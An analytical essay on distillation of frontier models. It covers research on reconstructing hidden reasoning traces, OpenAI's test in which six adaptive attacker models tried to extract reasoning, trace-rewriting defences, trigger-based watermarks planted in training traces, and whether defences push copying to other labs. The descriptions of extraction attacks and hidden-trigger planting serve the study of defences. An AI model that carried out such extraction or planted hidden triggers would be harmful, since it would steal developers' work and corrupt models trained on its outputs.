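A lab that copies a model will usually train the student further. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that most tests of defences miss this later training because they stop after fine-tuning. The researchers include an evaluation in Anthropic's August risk report among those tests.

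Their own experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6 as teachers. A weak model used each teacher's summaries and answers to write out plausible full working, and a small student model learned from it. After reinforcement learning, the student solved about as many hard maths problems as one trained on the real traces of Claude or GPT-5 mini. They could not make this comparison for Gemini because Google had already blocked the way to obtain its traces. The reconstructed working did not have to match the teacher's actual reasoning to be useful practice for the student.

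Reinforcement learning explains why rough material can be enough. It strengthens attempts that succeed, so it has nothing to work with until the student solves a problem at least once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 0.01% chance of success, 128 attempts produce at least one success about 1.3% of the time, compared with 72% if the chance is 1%. A student that still fails 99 times in 100 looks barely improved when tested straight after fine-tuning, but it now succeeds often enough to learn from its own successes. Javaheri and colleagues found this pattern when distillation widened the range of problems that students could solve given many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made them more reliable.

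OpenAI's result looks different because full traces kept their lead after reinforcement learning. Differences between the experiments could explain this. OpenAI's student learned directly from summaries, without anyone filling in the missing working. Its reinforcement learning was light, and its tests involved cybersecurity rather than maths. The Oxford-led team had the resources to run reinforcement learning only on students of up to 3 billion parameters, about a thousandth the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It also compared students mainly on harder problems, because copiers are likely to target problems that the teacher solves much better than the student does. On an easier set, reconstructed working sometimes made students forget more than full traces did. Hiding traces therefore seems to remove some of the benefit of distillation on long technical tasks, but probably far from all of it.

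### Learning from the visible work

In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained student models on the teacher's actions, such as the commands an agent sends to a program, without its full reasoning. Some runs also included short summaries of that reasoning. AppWorld tests agents on everyday tasks in simulated apps, and SWE-bench Verified tests them on real software faults.

| Student | Teacher | Material | Test | Before | After |
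| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | Actions | AppWorld | 7% | 18% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3.6-27B | Actions | AppWorld | 12% | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | Actions and summaries | AppWorld | 7% | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.6 Luna | Actions and summaries | AppWorld | 7% | 48% |
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.6 Luna | Actions and summaries | SWE-bench Verified | 3% | 28% |

The small student trained with summaries beat a student eight times its size trained only on actions. Changing the teacher to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna added another 13 points, but Luna's summaries also differ from those written for Qwen, so the change of teacher may not account for the whole gain. All the Luna output used to train the student was of a kind that OpenAI's API returns to ordinary customers.

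Anthropic's preserved thinking and OpenAI's similar rule protect hidden reasoning, but a copier can make large gains with a weak student model without it. Kimi K3, though, was already a strong agent before October, so it had less to gain from ordinary demonstrations than a 4-billion-parameter model that fails 93% of the time.

How much text a student needs is less clear. Javaheri and colleagues used one trace per question and went through the material once, so their results cannot show what a copier loses when it gets only a tenth as much. It is therefore hard to estimate how much capability copiers lost from the 90% to 99% cut in extracted reasoning that Anthropic reported in October. A copier could lose 90% of its supply and little of the benefit if the first few thousand traces teach most of what a student can absorb, but it would lose much more of the benefit if the student keeps improving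 with each new batch.

### OpenAI's test of its new safeguards

OpenAI measured its November defences by having six AI models try to extract reasoning from Astra and from GPT-6.2 Astra. The attackers saw only what an outside customer would see, and could change their approach in response to each reply. OpenAI averaged the success rates over all six:

| Reasoning the attacker sought | GPT-6 Astra, launch safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards | Attempts per success, before and after |
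| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% | 2 and 500 |
| From the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% | 4 and 111 |

The fall from 54.0% to 0.2% is a 270-fold improvement, but a copier can choose the easier target, so its best success rate fell only 60-fold, from 54.0% to 0.9%. At that rate, a million attempts would still yield 9,000 traces, compared with 540,000 before. The cost per trace would rise further if OpenAI also banned the accounts making the attempts.

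An average can also be much lower than the success rate of the best attacker, whose method is the only one a real copier would use. If all six attackers made the same number of attempts and five never obtained reasoning from the current question, the sixth must have succeeded 5.4% of the time.

The two columns differ in both model and safeguards, so some of the improvement may come from GPT-6.2 Astra itself. The test also can't cover a technique that none of the attackers thought of, and a well-funded lab can spend months looking for one. Still, a fall this large across six adaptive attackers is good evidence that exact traces became much harder to get in November.

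### Rewriting the reasoning so that it teaches badly

A lab could show customers a version of its model's reasoning that makes poor training text, instead of hiding the reasoning. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026), first posted in February, tested this approach. The teacher model solves a problem as usual. A second model then rewrites the reasoning, under instructions to make it less useful for training a student model while keeping the final answer and a coherent argument.

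Suppose a problem asks for the price of an $80 coat after a 15% discount. Normal working multiplies 80 by 0.15 to get 12, then subtracts 12 from 80 to get $68. Rewritten working could reach $68 in readable sentences but leave out the multiplication. The customer still gets the right price, but a student model that imitates the text learns to skip the multiplication, which fails when the numbers change.

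Ma and colleagues had a model search for the most damaging rewriting instructions. For each candidate, they trained several stand-in students on clean and on rewritten traces and calculated

score = average of (accuracy after clean traces − accuracy after rewritten traces)

The search model saw earlier instructions with their scores and proposed new ones. The best instructions gave these results on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems:

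| Model | GSM8K, clean | GSM8K, rewritten | MATH, clean | MATH, rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | 88.8% | 91.7% | 64.8% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B student | 30.1% | 5.9% | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B student | 57.7% | 8.6% | 15.4% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B student | 74.9% | 13.6% | 44.2% | 13.7% |

The teacher improved because the rewriting model corrected some of its mistakes. Astra and Claude are unlikely to benefit in the same way. The teacher in the experiment had 7 billion parameters and the rewriter had 120 billion, but a leading lab doesn't have a much stronger model to correct its best model's answers, so it would pay for the rewriting without getting the extra accuracy.

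The student models did so badly that a careful copier would probably notice. Javaheri and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-1.5B at 49.9% on GSM8K with no further training. The test conditions differed, but a score of 13.6% suggests that training on the rewritten traces made the student worse. A lab that tests its model after each round of training would see the drop and discard the traces. The defence would have kept the lab from benefiting from the traces, but it would not have secretly damaged the finished model.

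Ma and colleagues also tested two ways to counter the defence. Paraphrasing the traces before training and giving more weight to the key steps both made the damage worse. However, Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues (2026) found in *The Distillation Game* that students trained with a focus on the most valuable examples recover substantially more capability than standard tests of leading defences suggest.

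The more serious unknown is whether these defences still work after reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues tested an older one called antidistillation sampling, which alters the teacher's choice of words to harm students. At settings that reduced the teacher's performance by 10% or 30%, the damage to the student almost disappeared after reinforcement learning. Only a setting that reduced it by 86% did lasting harm. Trace rewriting hurts students much more without reducing the teacher's accuracy, so its effect might last longer, but Ma and colleagues tested it mainly with fine-tuning. A copier could also discard the rewritten working and keep the correct answers, which are all it needs to score a student's own attempts at a maths problem.

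Paying customers would also lose out, because an engineer who reads a trace to find out why an agent made a mistake would be reading text designed to be a bad guide to the problem. Rewritten working could mislead the engineer, whereas a summary only leaves out detail.

Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any defence applied to one reply at a time can work broadly, because a researcher who wants a proof and a copier who wants training text may send the same request. They see more promise in judging many related requests together while a campaign is still running. Copiers make that hard by spreading requests over many accounts.

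### Watermarks

Rewriting traces can also help detect copying. Ma and colleagues inserted an arbitrary association between a trigger and a target into 10% of the teacher's traces. A student trained on these traces tends to learn the association along with the maths. To check a suspect model, the teacher's owner asks it questions containing the trigger and looks for the target in its replies.

They repeated the check 100 times for each student and each number of questions:

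| Student | Detected with 5 questions | Detected with 20 questions | False alarms with 20 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55% | 99% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 100% | 0% |

A false alarm means finding the watermark in a model that was never trained on the traces. Asking more questions helps because each one is another chance for the association to appear. If one question reveals it 15% of the time, five will reveal it 56% of the time and twenty 96%, close to the results for Llama-3.2-3B.

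The watermark barely changed the students' accuracy, so a copier would have little reason to suspect it. Three methods of removing it failed and cut accuracy by 22 to 57 percentage points. But the copier in these tests did not know what the watermark was. Someone who found out could search for and delete it, so a lab would have to keep it secret and probably change it often.

A positive result would show that text from the teacher reached the suspect model, but not how it got there. If Kimi K3.1 Pro carried a watermark from Astra, Moonshot might have extracted the text itself, bought transcripts from a reseller, or trained on an open model whose developer had done either. In a dispute about fraudulent accounts, the lab would still need account records.

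### Looking for a teacher in the finished model

Without a known watermark, outsiders have to look for similarities between models' outputs. Shared phrasing, shared mistakes or a model often identifying itself as another can all suggest that one was trained on the other's outputs. Performance tests such as those by Artificial Analysis measure Kimi K3.1 Pro's abilities but don't show where they came from.

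How far a clue should move a reader depends on how often it would turn up anyway:

odds after the clue = odds before × (chance if the model was copied ÷ chance if it was not)

If a turn of phrase appeared in 90% of models trained on Astra and 30% of others, finding it in a model would triple the odds that the model was trained on Astra, raising a 50% probability to 75%. The watermark on Llama-3.1-8B, with 100% detection and 2% false alarms, would multiply the odds by 50 and raise the same 50% to 98%. Ordinary resemblance is probably closer to the first case, because text written by GPT and Claude is all over the web and labs around the world train on similar problems.

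A lack of resemblance doesn't prove that a model wasn't distilled from another, either. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained American open models on financial reasoning written by DeepSeek V4 Flash. On 76 pairs of questions, the teacher scored 45 points higher for censorship on subjects sensitive in China than on matched controls. None of the students acquired this pattern, although their financial reasoning improved, probably because financial problems rarely involve subjects the teacher censors. A student trained on Astra's programming work could likewise get better at programming without sounding like Astra in conversation.

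In the same study, a model trained on its own outputs reached the same financial score as one taught by DeepSeek. Yu and colleagues tested one narrow skill, and they work for CTGT, the company that makes the resulting finance model, but their result is still a reason not to treat a sudden jump in scores as proof that a model copied a hidden teacher.

Testers would do best to run the published weights of V4.1-Flash 1017 on their own computers, because Anthropic says DeepSeek's service passed some requests to Claude in the summer.

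Both October releases were updates to earlier models, so testers can also compare each one with its predecessor, which is a better test than simply searching for Astra's style. If each update moved the model towards Astra more than towards Claude or Gemini, that would support The Information's account much better than resemblance in the finished model alone. The comparison still could not distinguish direct extraction from bought transcripts, or show how much of the improvement came from Astra.

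### How much do Chinese labs owe to distillation?

Sceptics hold that distillation no longer drives these labs' progress, and that their own engineering and reinforcement learning now do most of the work. Javaheri and colleagues' maths experiments, which used an open Qwen model as the teacher, give that view some support. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in seven of the eight students they compared. They trained five students with both:

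| Student | Untrained | Reinforcement learning only | Distillation, then reinforcement learning | Points added by distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 40.3% | 41.6% | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 64.6% | 65.1% | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 72.6% | 73.1% | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 24.3% | 30.5% | 6.2 |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 14.7% | 21.5% | 6.8 |

Student models that were already reasonably good at maths gained about a point or less from the teacher, while those that started out very weak gained more than six. Kimi K3 was a capable model before Astra came out, so it may resemble the stronger students. K3.1 Pro beat Astra on some tests, which also fits the sceptics' view.

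The timing of China's progress is more ambiguous. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, uses an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap between the best American and Chinese models on that index shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November. Most of the catching up therefore came before the campaigns that Anthropic has counted. But copying may have started earlier. Just Security notes that Microsoft's researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024. SCSP accepts that Chinese labs have made real engineering gains, and that benchmarks cannot separate those from the effects of distillation.

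Just Security also quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, who said that theft through distillation was "part of the reason" for the rapid progress of Chinese models. Many sceptics could accept this modest claim, but they disagree with him mainly about how much of the progress distillation explains.

The better reply to the sceptics is that reinforcement learning and distillation work together, since the combination did best in all five students above. The maths experiments also leave out what a strong teacher contributes by writing problems and scoring attempts. On long programming tasks, a teacher like Astra could therefore be worth considerably more than half a point.

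The labs' behaviour also suggests that copied outputs are valuable. By Anthropic's count, DeepSeek made 12.1 million exchanges with Claude in two weeks of July, despite some expense and the risk of sanctions. It probably expected a benefit to its training, although some of the traffic served its customers instead. People close to Moonshot and Z.ai also blamed delays partly on blocked distillation.

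To measure the contribution properly, Moonshot would have to repeat the post-training of K3.1 Pro with the same amount of computation but without any text, tasks or scores from American models, then test both versions. Moonshot has the records and the base model to do this, but it has little reason to publish the result if the gap between the versions is large.

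## Whether defences at one lab move extraction to another

A developer that loses access to a model whose outputs are worth copying has a reason to look for another. But taking outputs from a second lab's model counts as displacement only if the developer would not have taken them had the first lab left its defences unchanged.

Other explanations fit much of the same evidence. A copier may follow the strongest model, in which case it would have moved anyway. It may use several teachers at once, so that a source who mentions the newest one makes an addition sound like a move. Or the defences may have worked, and the copier now gets less from all the labs together. More than one of these can be true in the same month, so it helps to treat displacement as a fraction:

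displacement rate = extra exchanges at other labs because of the defences ÷ exchanges lost at the first lab because of them

Suppose that, without new defences at Anthropic, a copier would have taken 10 million exchanges a month from Claude and 5 million from Astra. With the defences, it takes 2 million from Claude and 9 million from Astra. The defences reduced its exchanges with Claude by 8 million and led it to take 4 million more from Astra, so the displacement rate is 50%. The 5 million it would have taken from Astra anyway don't count as displaced. Outsiders have none of these four numbers for any real lab, and no company can observe the two for what would have happened without the defences.

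### How a copier might choose a teacher

A simple model shows why a change of teacher is hard to interpret. Assume that a copier prefers the teacher with the highest

yield = s × v ÷ c

where v is the value of an exchange for training, s is the chance of obtaining it, and c is its cost, including the cost of replacing banned accounts. All the numbers below are invented. Claude starts with v = 10 and its rival with v = 9. For both, s = 0.9 and c = 1.

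| Situation | Claude's yield | Rival's yield | Copier uses | Change from the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 9 | 8.1 | Claude | – |
| Claude's defences cut its s to 0.4 | 4 | 8.1 | Rival | −10% |
| Rival releases a model with v = 12 | 9 | 10.8 | Rival | +20% |
| Claude's defences and the new rival model together | 4 | 10.8 | Rival | +20% |
| Both labs' defences cut s to 0.4, no new model | 4 | 3.6 | Claude | −56% |

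When Claude's defences cut s to 0.4, the copier moves to the rival and loses only a tenth, because the rival was nearly as good. The copier also moves when the rival releases a better model, even if Claude has no defences. The move alone therefore isn't enough to tell which happened. The copier's results are more informative, since they get worse in the first case and improve in the second.

If the defences and the rival's new model arrive together, as they did in early September, the copier would have left Claude even without the defences. The defences can still matter later, once the rival's model ages or its maker tightens access, because Claude then offers the copier a yield of 4 instead of 9.

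The copier leaves Claude once s falls below 0.81, the point at which Claude yields 8.1. Cutting s further, to 0.4 or 0.04, protects Claude better, but the copier loses nothing more. The large reduction Anthropic announced in October could therefore have had little effect on what Chinese labs learned, if they could still use a comparable teacher.

The copier loses much of its yield only if several labs defend themselves. If both labs in the example do so, it loses more than half. A third lab with v = 8.5 and the original s of 0.9 would restore most of that loss, because its yield of 7.65 is only 15% below the starting yield. The December reports about Gemini describe something like this.

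Defences can also reduce v. In OpenAI's experiment, a student trained on summaries scored 73% to 80% as high as one trained on full reasoning traces. If hiding the trace cuts Claude's v from 10 to 8, its yield drops to 7.2 and the copier prefers the rival, even though Claude still answers as many of the copier's requests as before.

The example so far assumes that the copier uses one teacher at a time. In practice, the second million programming solutions from a model probably teach a student less than the first. Suppose the copier buys three equal batches, and each further batch from the same teacher is worth half the one before. At first it buys two batches from Claude, worth 9 and 4.5, and one from the rival, worth 8.1. After Claude's defences cut s to 0.4, it buys two from the rival, worth 8.1 and 4.05, and one from Claude, worth 4. Its total yield falls by about a quarter, from 21.6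 to 16.15. A source could then accurately say that the copier relied heavily on the rival, but that would not mean it had abandoned Claude.

The model leaves out the difficulty of switching, which seems to be low. The proxy services that Anthropic described in February resold other companies' models as well as Claude, and some of Anthropic's industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. A lab that buys through such a service may need to change little more than the model name in its requests.

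### New models attract copiers and customers

MiniMax is the clearest example of a copier following a new model. It redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release. Anthropic doesn't report that the older model had become harder to copy, so MiniMax probably moved because it wanted the new one.

However, MiniMax moved from one Claude model to another, and presumably already had the accounts it needed. Its speed shows how fast a copier can redirect its prompts, but not how fast it can build up access to another company's models. More than half its traffic stayed on the older model, perhaps because MiniMax had work to finish there or wanted outputs from both.

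Ordinary customers are a useful comparison because defences against distillation affect few of them. If they also moved from Claude to Astra in September, price and quality alone gave people a reason to move.

Many customers appear to have moved from Anthropic's models to OpenAI's. The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, gives figures from Ramp, whose corporate cards and payment software record what businesses spend. Astra accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI that Ramp tracked, and Claude Fable for about 8%. On OpenRouter, customers spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's in a week of mid-September, for the first time in more than two and a half years. 凤凰网 describes an OpenRouter chart that compares only those two companies, measured in tokens. Anthropic had more than half of their combined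 total from January to June, but OpenAI had about 65% in the first week of September.

The Ramp comparison is between one OpenAI model and one Anthropic product line. A business that upgraded to Astra from an older OpenAI model would raise Astra's share without leaving Claude. Fable's 8% also doesn't count businesses using Claude Opus, and according to 凤凰网, many business customers had chosen the cheaper Opus 5 over Fable.

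Astra also can't explain the whole change. OpenAI released it on 3 September, at first only to selected organisations, so it can hardly have produced all of OpenAI's lead in the first week of the month. *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum* (Chang, 2026) had already reported on 25 August that OpenAI was gaining on Anthropic in Ramp's data on more than 70,000 American companies. Some customers were therefore moving towards OpenAI before Astra came out and before Anthropic introduced preserved thinking. The campaign that OpenAI linked to people at Moonshot also began before either event.

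Customers often switch models even when nobody is trying to keep them out. Tunguz (2025), an investor who writes about software, used OpenRouter data to report that most models lose 60% to 70% of their users within a month. Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than most but kept only 40% to 50%. A copier that left Claude a few weeks after a strong rival appeared would have behaved much like other customers.

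With enough data, legitimate customers could serve as a control group. Suppose that between August and October, Claude's share of customers' use fell by 15 percentage points and its share of copiers' extraction fell by 35. The 20-point difference would be a rough estimate of the defences' effect. It might be slightly too low, because preserved thinking caused errors in some developers' software and could have driven away a few legitimate customers too. Nobody has published the data on copiers that this comparison needs.

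Copiers can use OpenRouter too, but their traffic is probably too small to distort its record of ordinary demand. Anthropic's September report attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba for May to July. If those exchanges were as long as Lambert estimated for the ones in Anthropic's February accusation, they would average between 0.1 trillion and 0.3 trillion tokens a week. OpenRouter handled 210 trillion in the week to 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). A campaign as large as Alibaba's, run entirely through OpenRouter, would have made up about 0.14% of that traffic at most. That share is also too small for anyone to detect such a campaign from OpenRouter's totals.

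Chinese models had led OpenRouter by tokens for 30 weeks in a row, and DeepSeek models held the top two places. That ranking is little help in choosing a model to copy, because DeepSeek needs a teacher that can do things its own models can't. Spending is a better guide to which models customers consider worth a high price.

Copiers don't simply pick the most powerful model, though. The White House alleged in July that Moonshot had targeted Fable 5, which Chow described as Anthropic's most powerful model, but the campaigns in Anthropic's September report mainly used Opus. In terms of the model above, Fable may have had a higher v but also a higher c, which would explain why many paying customers preferred Opus too. Fable's stronger classifiers may also have lowered s for copiers.

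### Evidence that defences drove copiers away

Anthropic's September report, which predates the stories about Astra, contains the most specific evidence of displacement. After safeguards spoiled Zhipu's attempt to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, Zhipu turned to Opus 4.6 and another American lab's model, which it thought less well protected. Some of the extraction therefore moved to an older Anthropic model. The case involves one lab and one narrow skill, and Anthropic is the only source for it, but it includes a motive for switching models, which the October coverage of DeepSeek and Moonshot lacked.

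November was a better test of the press reports than September. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models that month, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, with stricter protection for their reasoning. Reuters' source said that Moonshot had turned to Google and Meta instead, although a copier that simply followed new and powerful models would have wanted the new releases as well.

Google's part in the shift can be explained without defences at other labs, because ordinary customers were moving to Gemini at the same time. CFi.CN's *Gemini模型表现突出 谷歌AI支出反超Anthropic* (2026) reports that on Sunday 29 November, Google took 51.5% of the money that OpenRouter's customers spent on Google's and Anthropic's models combined. Its share had risen by more than ten percentage points in a week. Google had already overtaken OpenAI, and spending on its models had grown markedly after it launched Gemini 4 Neon in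 November. OpenRouter's head of insights said that developers chose Gemini mainly for its performance on complex coding tasks, and less for its price.

EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) dates the lead to 30 November and cautions that it covers one platform, not the whole market. The figure is also for a single day, but it helps clarify when Gemini 4 became available. Faisal gives 2 December as the official release date for Neon, but customers were evidently paying for it in November, so copiers had access to it at least slightly earlier than that date implies.

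A move to Meta is harder to explain by the appeal of its models alone. Muse Wonder had come close to Claude Opus 5.5 on one test of professional work, but there is no mention of a rush to Meta in either account of OpenRouter's spending. If Moonshot chose Meta's models over Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, it probably considered how much it could extract from each as well as how good each was.

The reported slowdown at Moonshot also suggests that defences played a part. A person familiar with the company said that safeguards had slowed its work, whereas a copier that switches to a better model should get more for its effort. According to Faisal's summary of the December report, copiers had so far gained little from Gemini. This is consistent with Gemini being a second-best substitute, although a few weeks with any new model might yield little.

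AIAIAI.FYI's December report, *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026), makes the broadest claim, that many Chinese developers moved because of the crackdowns, but its evidence is limited. The report attributes its information about Google's response to two people familiar with Google DeepMind's internal discussions. The site labels the story a rumour because it depends on one outlet and unnamed sources.

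The evidence that defences moved extraction to other labs is much stronger for November than for September. In September, Astra attracted customers whom nobody was blocking, and no source said that DeepSeek or Moonshot had left Claude because of its defences. By late November, one source had blamed safeguards for Moonshot's difficulties, and Moonshot had reportedly turned to at least one teacher model that was not an obvious first choice.

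### Using several teachers at once

Moonshot probably had more than one main teacher at a time, whereas a "shift" from Claude to Astra to Gemini implies a single one. On 10 September, Anthropic attributed 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. OpenAI's accusation against the same company, which Ruberry reported, followed on 30 September, and both accusations covered July. Google had complained about large-scale copying of Gemini as early as February, but didn't name the copiers.

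A lab that already has accounts with several companies can respond to tighter defences at one by sending more of its prompts to the others the same day. This shift would be hard to see, and it could reverse just as quickly if the defences failed.

Moonshot could also have had good reasons to add Astra while it still had access to Claude. Different models make different mistakes, so a developer can give two teacher models the same question and keep only the answers that match. One may be better at writing software and the other at scoring the student model's attempts.

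Claude's share of Chinese labs' extraction could also have fallen while the number of exchanges with Claude rose. The same can happen with spending on OpenRouter, which EconoTimes reports rose 7.6-fold between early January and mid-November. A company whose share of that spending halved over the period would still have taken in 3.8 times as much at the end as at the start.

### Whether copying fell overall

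Anthropic's announced cut of 90% to 99% covered only the reasoning that copiers took from Claude. A real reduction would require a fall in the total amount of useful material they obtained, including from other labs' models and through every other route to Claude.

One of those routes bypasses Anthropic's accounts. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, judged that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, while purchases of third-party conversations remain hard to catch. SenseTime had obtained Claude transcripts that way. A copier that stopped querying Claude and bought transcripts instead would still be training on Claude's outputs.

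The delays at Moonshot and Z.ai, which Reuters' sources blamed at least partly on safeguards, are better evidence of a real loss because they concern what the labs could build. The obvious alternative explanation is the American rules on overseas computing. Constantin reports that since 19 November, data centres abroad have needed a licence to supply Chinese AI companies with more than a set amount of computing power.

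The new rules don't explain Z.ai's original delay very well. A model of about 3 trillion parameters that was due in November should have finished most of its training before the 19th. Data centres may have turned Chinese customers away in anticipation, but Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. Safeguards are a more plausible cause of the missed November date than the rules, and ordinary engineering trouble is at least as plausible as either. The rules better explain any further delay into 2027.

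Moonshot's position is different because it rents its computing abroad. Constantin reports that the company is looking harder for European capacity and intends to contact chipmakers in China. If it lost all access to overseas computing, the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more. That estimate concerns only computing and doesn't measure the effect of losing Claude or Astra as a teacher model.

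Scarce computing could even make copied outputs more attractive, because fine-tuning on a teacher model's answers usually takes much less computation than having a student model try each problem hundreds of times. The Information reported a rush to Gemini two weeks after the rules took effect, and some of it may have been a response to the rules as well as to the crackdowns at Anthropic and OpenAI.

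Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts China's possible lag in AI at up to nine months and links it to export controls, China's still-maturing chips and the distillation crackdown. Even if the lag turns out to be nine months, that figure won't show how much of it the crackdown caused.

Benchmark scores will have the same weakness, but they provide a starting point. SCSP puts Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158 on the index it uses to compare American and Chinese models. That five-point gap dates from the summer, when extraction from Claude was heavy. If the autumn's defences set Chinese labs back much, the gap should widen over the next few generations of models, but scarcer chips or faster American progress could also widen it.

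Criminologists have long studied whether better locks or cameras in one place just send offenders elsewhere. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed about a hundred evaluations of such measures and found displacement in roughly a quarter of cases. About as often, the benefits spread to places without the new measures. Where crime did move to nearby areas, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction achieved. Displacement among American AI models could well be more complete, because several are close substitutes and AI labs that distil other companies' models, with their budgets, staff and release dates, may be more persistent than most burglars. The benefits of one lab's defences may also spread, because resellers often serve several companies' models. If one company's investigation causes a reseller to lose its payment cards or relay servers, the reseller may become a worse supplier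 of all of them.

### Data that would separate the explanations

The most useful figures would be weekly ones for a single distiller from July to December. Anthropic would need to count attempts to extract Claude's outputs separately from successes, because a fall in successes alone is consistent with almost every explanation.

| Explanation | Attempts on Claude | Success rate on Claude | Useful output from all labs |
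| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Displacement | Fall after success rate drops | Falls first | Falls less than output from Claude |
| Following the strongest model | Fall after a rival's release | Steady | Steady or rises |
| Adding another teacher | Steady | Steady | Rises |
| Real reduction | May fall or continue | Falls | Falls by about as much as output from Claude |

These patterns would be less clear if there were several causes, but the order of events would still help distinguish them. If DeepSeek's attempts to recover Claude's reasoning began failing in the first days of September and its traffic dropped a week later, the defences would be a likely cause. If its attempts were still succeeding when the traffic dropped, Astra would be the better explanation.

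Anthropic also created a natural experiment when it introduced preserved thinking. On Fable 5.1, the rule applied only to API accounts created on or after 31 August. Copiers with either kind of account could switch to Astra three days after that date. If extraction collapsed on accounts opened in the week after the cutoff but continued on those opened the week before, the rule must have mattered. If extraction fell equally on both, Astra probably drew the copiers away. However, a copier that discovered the difference would move its traffic to older accounts, which would make the rule look more effective than it was.

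Later releases will provide more tests. Investors told Reuters that they expect the lead to pass repeatedly between the major developers, The Straits Times reports. Whenever the best model is also the best defended, copiers will have to choose between quality and ease of access. Defences have probably been a major cause of their moves between labs if they settle for a weaker model with looser controls, and a minor cause if they choose the best model anyway.

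Anthropic could publish attempts and success rates for Claude without other companies' data. The last column of the table is harder to fill in, because Anthropic can see DeepSeek's traffic leave but not whether it moves to OpenAI or Google. Those companies would have to match accounts, payment details and network addresses to recognise the same operator. Even their combined records would leave out purchased transcripts, which only the copiers and their suppliers can count.

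## Information sharing and government measures

If copiers turn to whichever strong model is easiest to access, better defences at one lab may only shift the copying to another. The usual proposal is to defend all the models together. American labs have started sharing information about attacks, with the US government's encouragement. The government has also considered punishing the copiers, and in November it restricted the computing power they can rent abroad.

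### What the labs share

The labs' main channel for sharing information is the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. The Forum published an issue brief on distillation on 23 February, the day Anthropic accused the three Chinese labs. The brief lists methods and targets but does not set up a system for exchanging data. In one method, a distiller asks a strong model to grade an answer and explain the grade in full, then keeps the explanation as training text. A company building software for schools might send the same request. The Forum notes that every method it lists has harmless uses, so a lab usually needs to know something about the sender as well as the prompt.

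By early April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about attacks through the Forum, as Urwin (2026) reported in *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. The exchange was limited. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites an April Bloomberg report that the companies were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed them to share.

The July campaign against OpenAI led to a more concrete example of information sharing. OpenAI found that other companies' models had the same weakness, which let outsiders recover hidden reasoning, and it alerted the industry. A warning like this contains no customer data and can help a lab fix a flaw before anyone exploits it. Each lab still has to fix its own models, though, and OpenAI began tying reasoning to the conversation that produced it at least two months after Anthropic did.

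### What shared records can catch

CNAS wants developers, cloud companies and routing services to share account details, network addresses, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Two companies that receive the same prompt compute the same code, so they can find the match without showing each other the prompt. CNAS takes the idea from the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members share hashes of terrorist material so that each can remove it quickly.

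Ordinary hashes would catch only copiers who reuse identical prompts, because changing one comma produces a completely different hash. A copier could avoid a match by having a cheap model reword every prompt. To catch reworded prompts, the companies would need hashes that stay similar when the texts are similar, but these reveal more about what customers wrote.

Payment cards are harder to vary than prompts. Suppose a reseller uses one stolen card at three labs, and each lab independently has a 30% chance of spotting it. Without sharing, the card has a 70% chance of surviving at any one lab. If all three labs act on each other's warnings, it survives only when none of them spots it:

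0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, or about 34%

Sharing warnings also spreads mistakes. Suppose each of three labs wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate customers, the errors are independent, and each lab automatically bans anyone another lab flags. About 0.3% of legitimate customers who use all three would then lose access to all of them. Labs could prevent many of these wrongful bans by investigating another lab's warning before acting on it, but this would give anyone copying a model more time.

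These measures don't stop a copier from buying saved conversations, because the copier never sends the lab a request and there is no account to report. They also don't stop copying from open-weight models, because anyone who has downloaded one can collect its outputs on their own computers. Some copiers also run their own routing software, such as the free program LiteLLM, so no outside company has records linking the requests they send to different labs.

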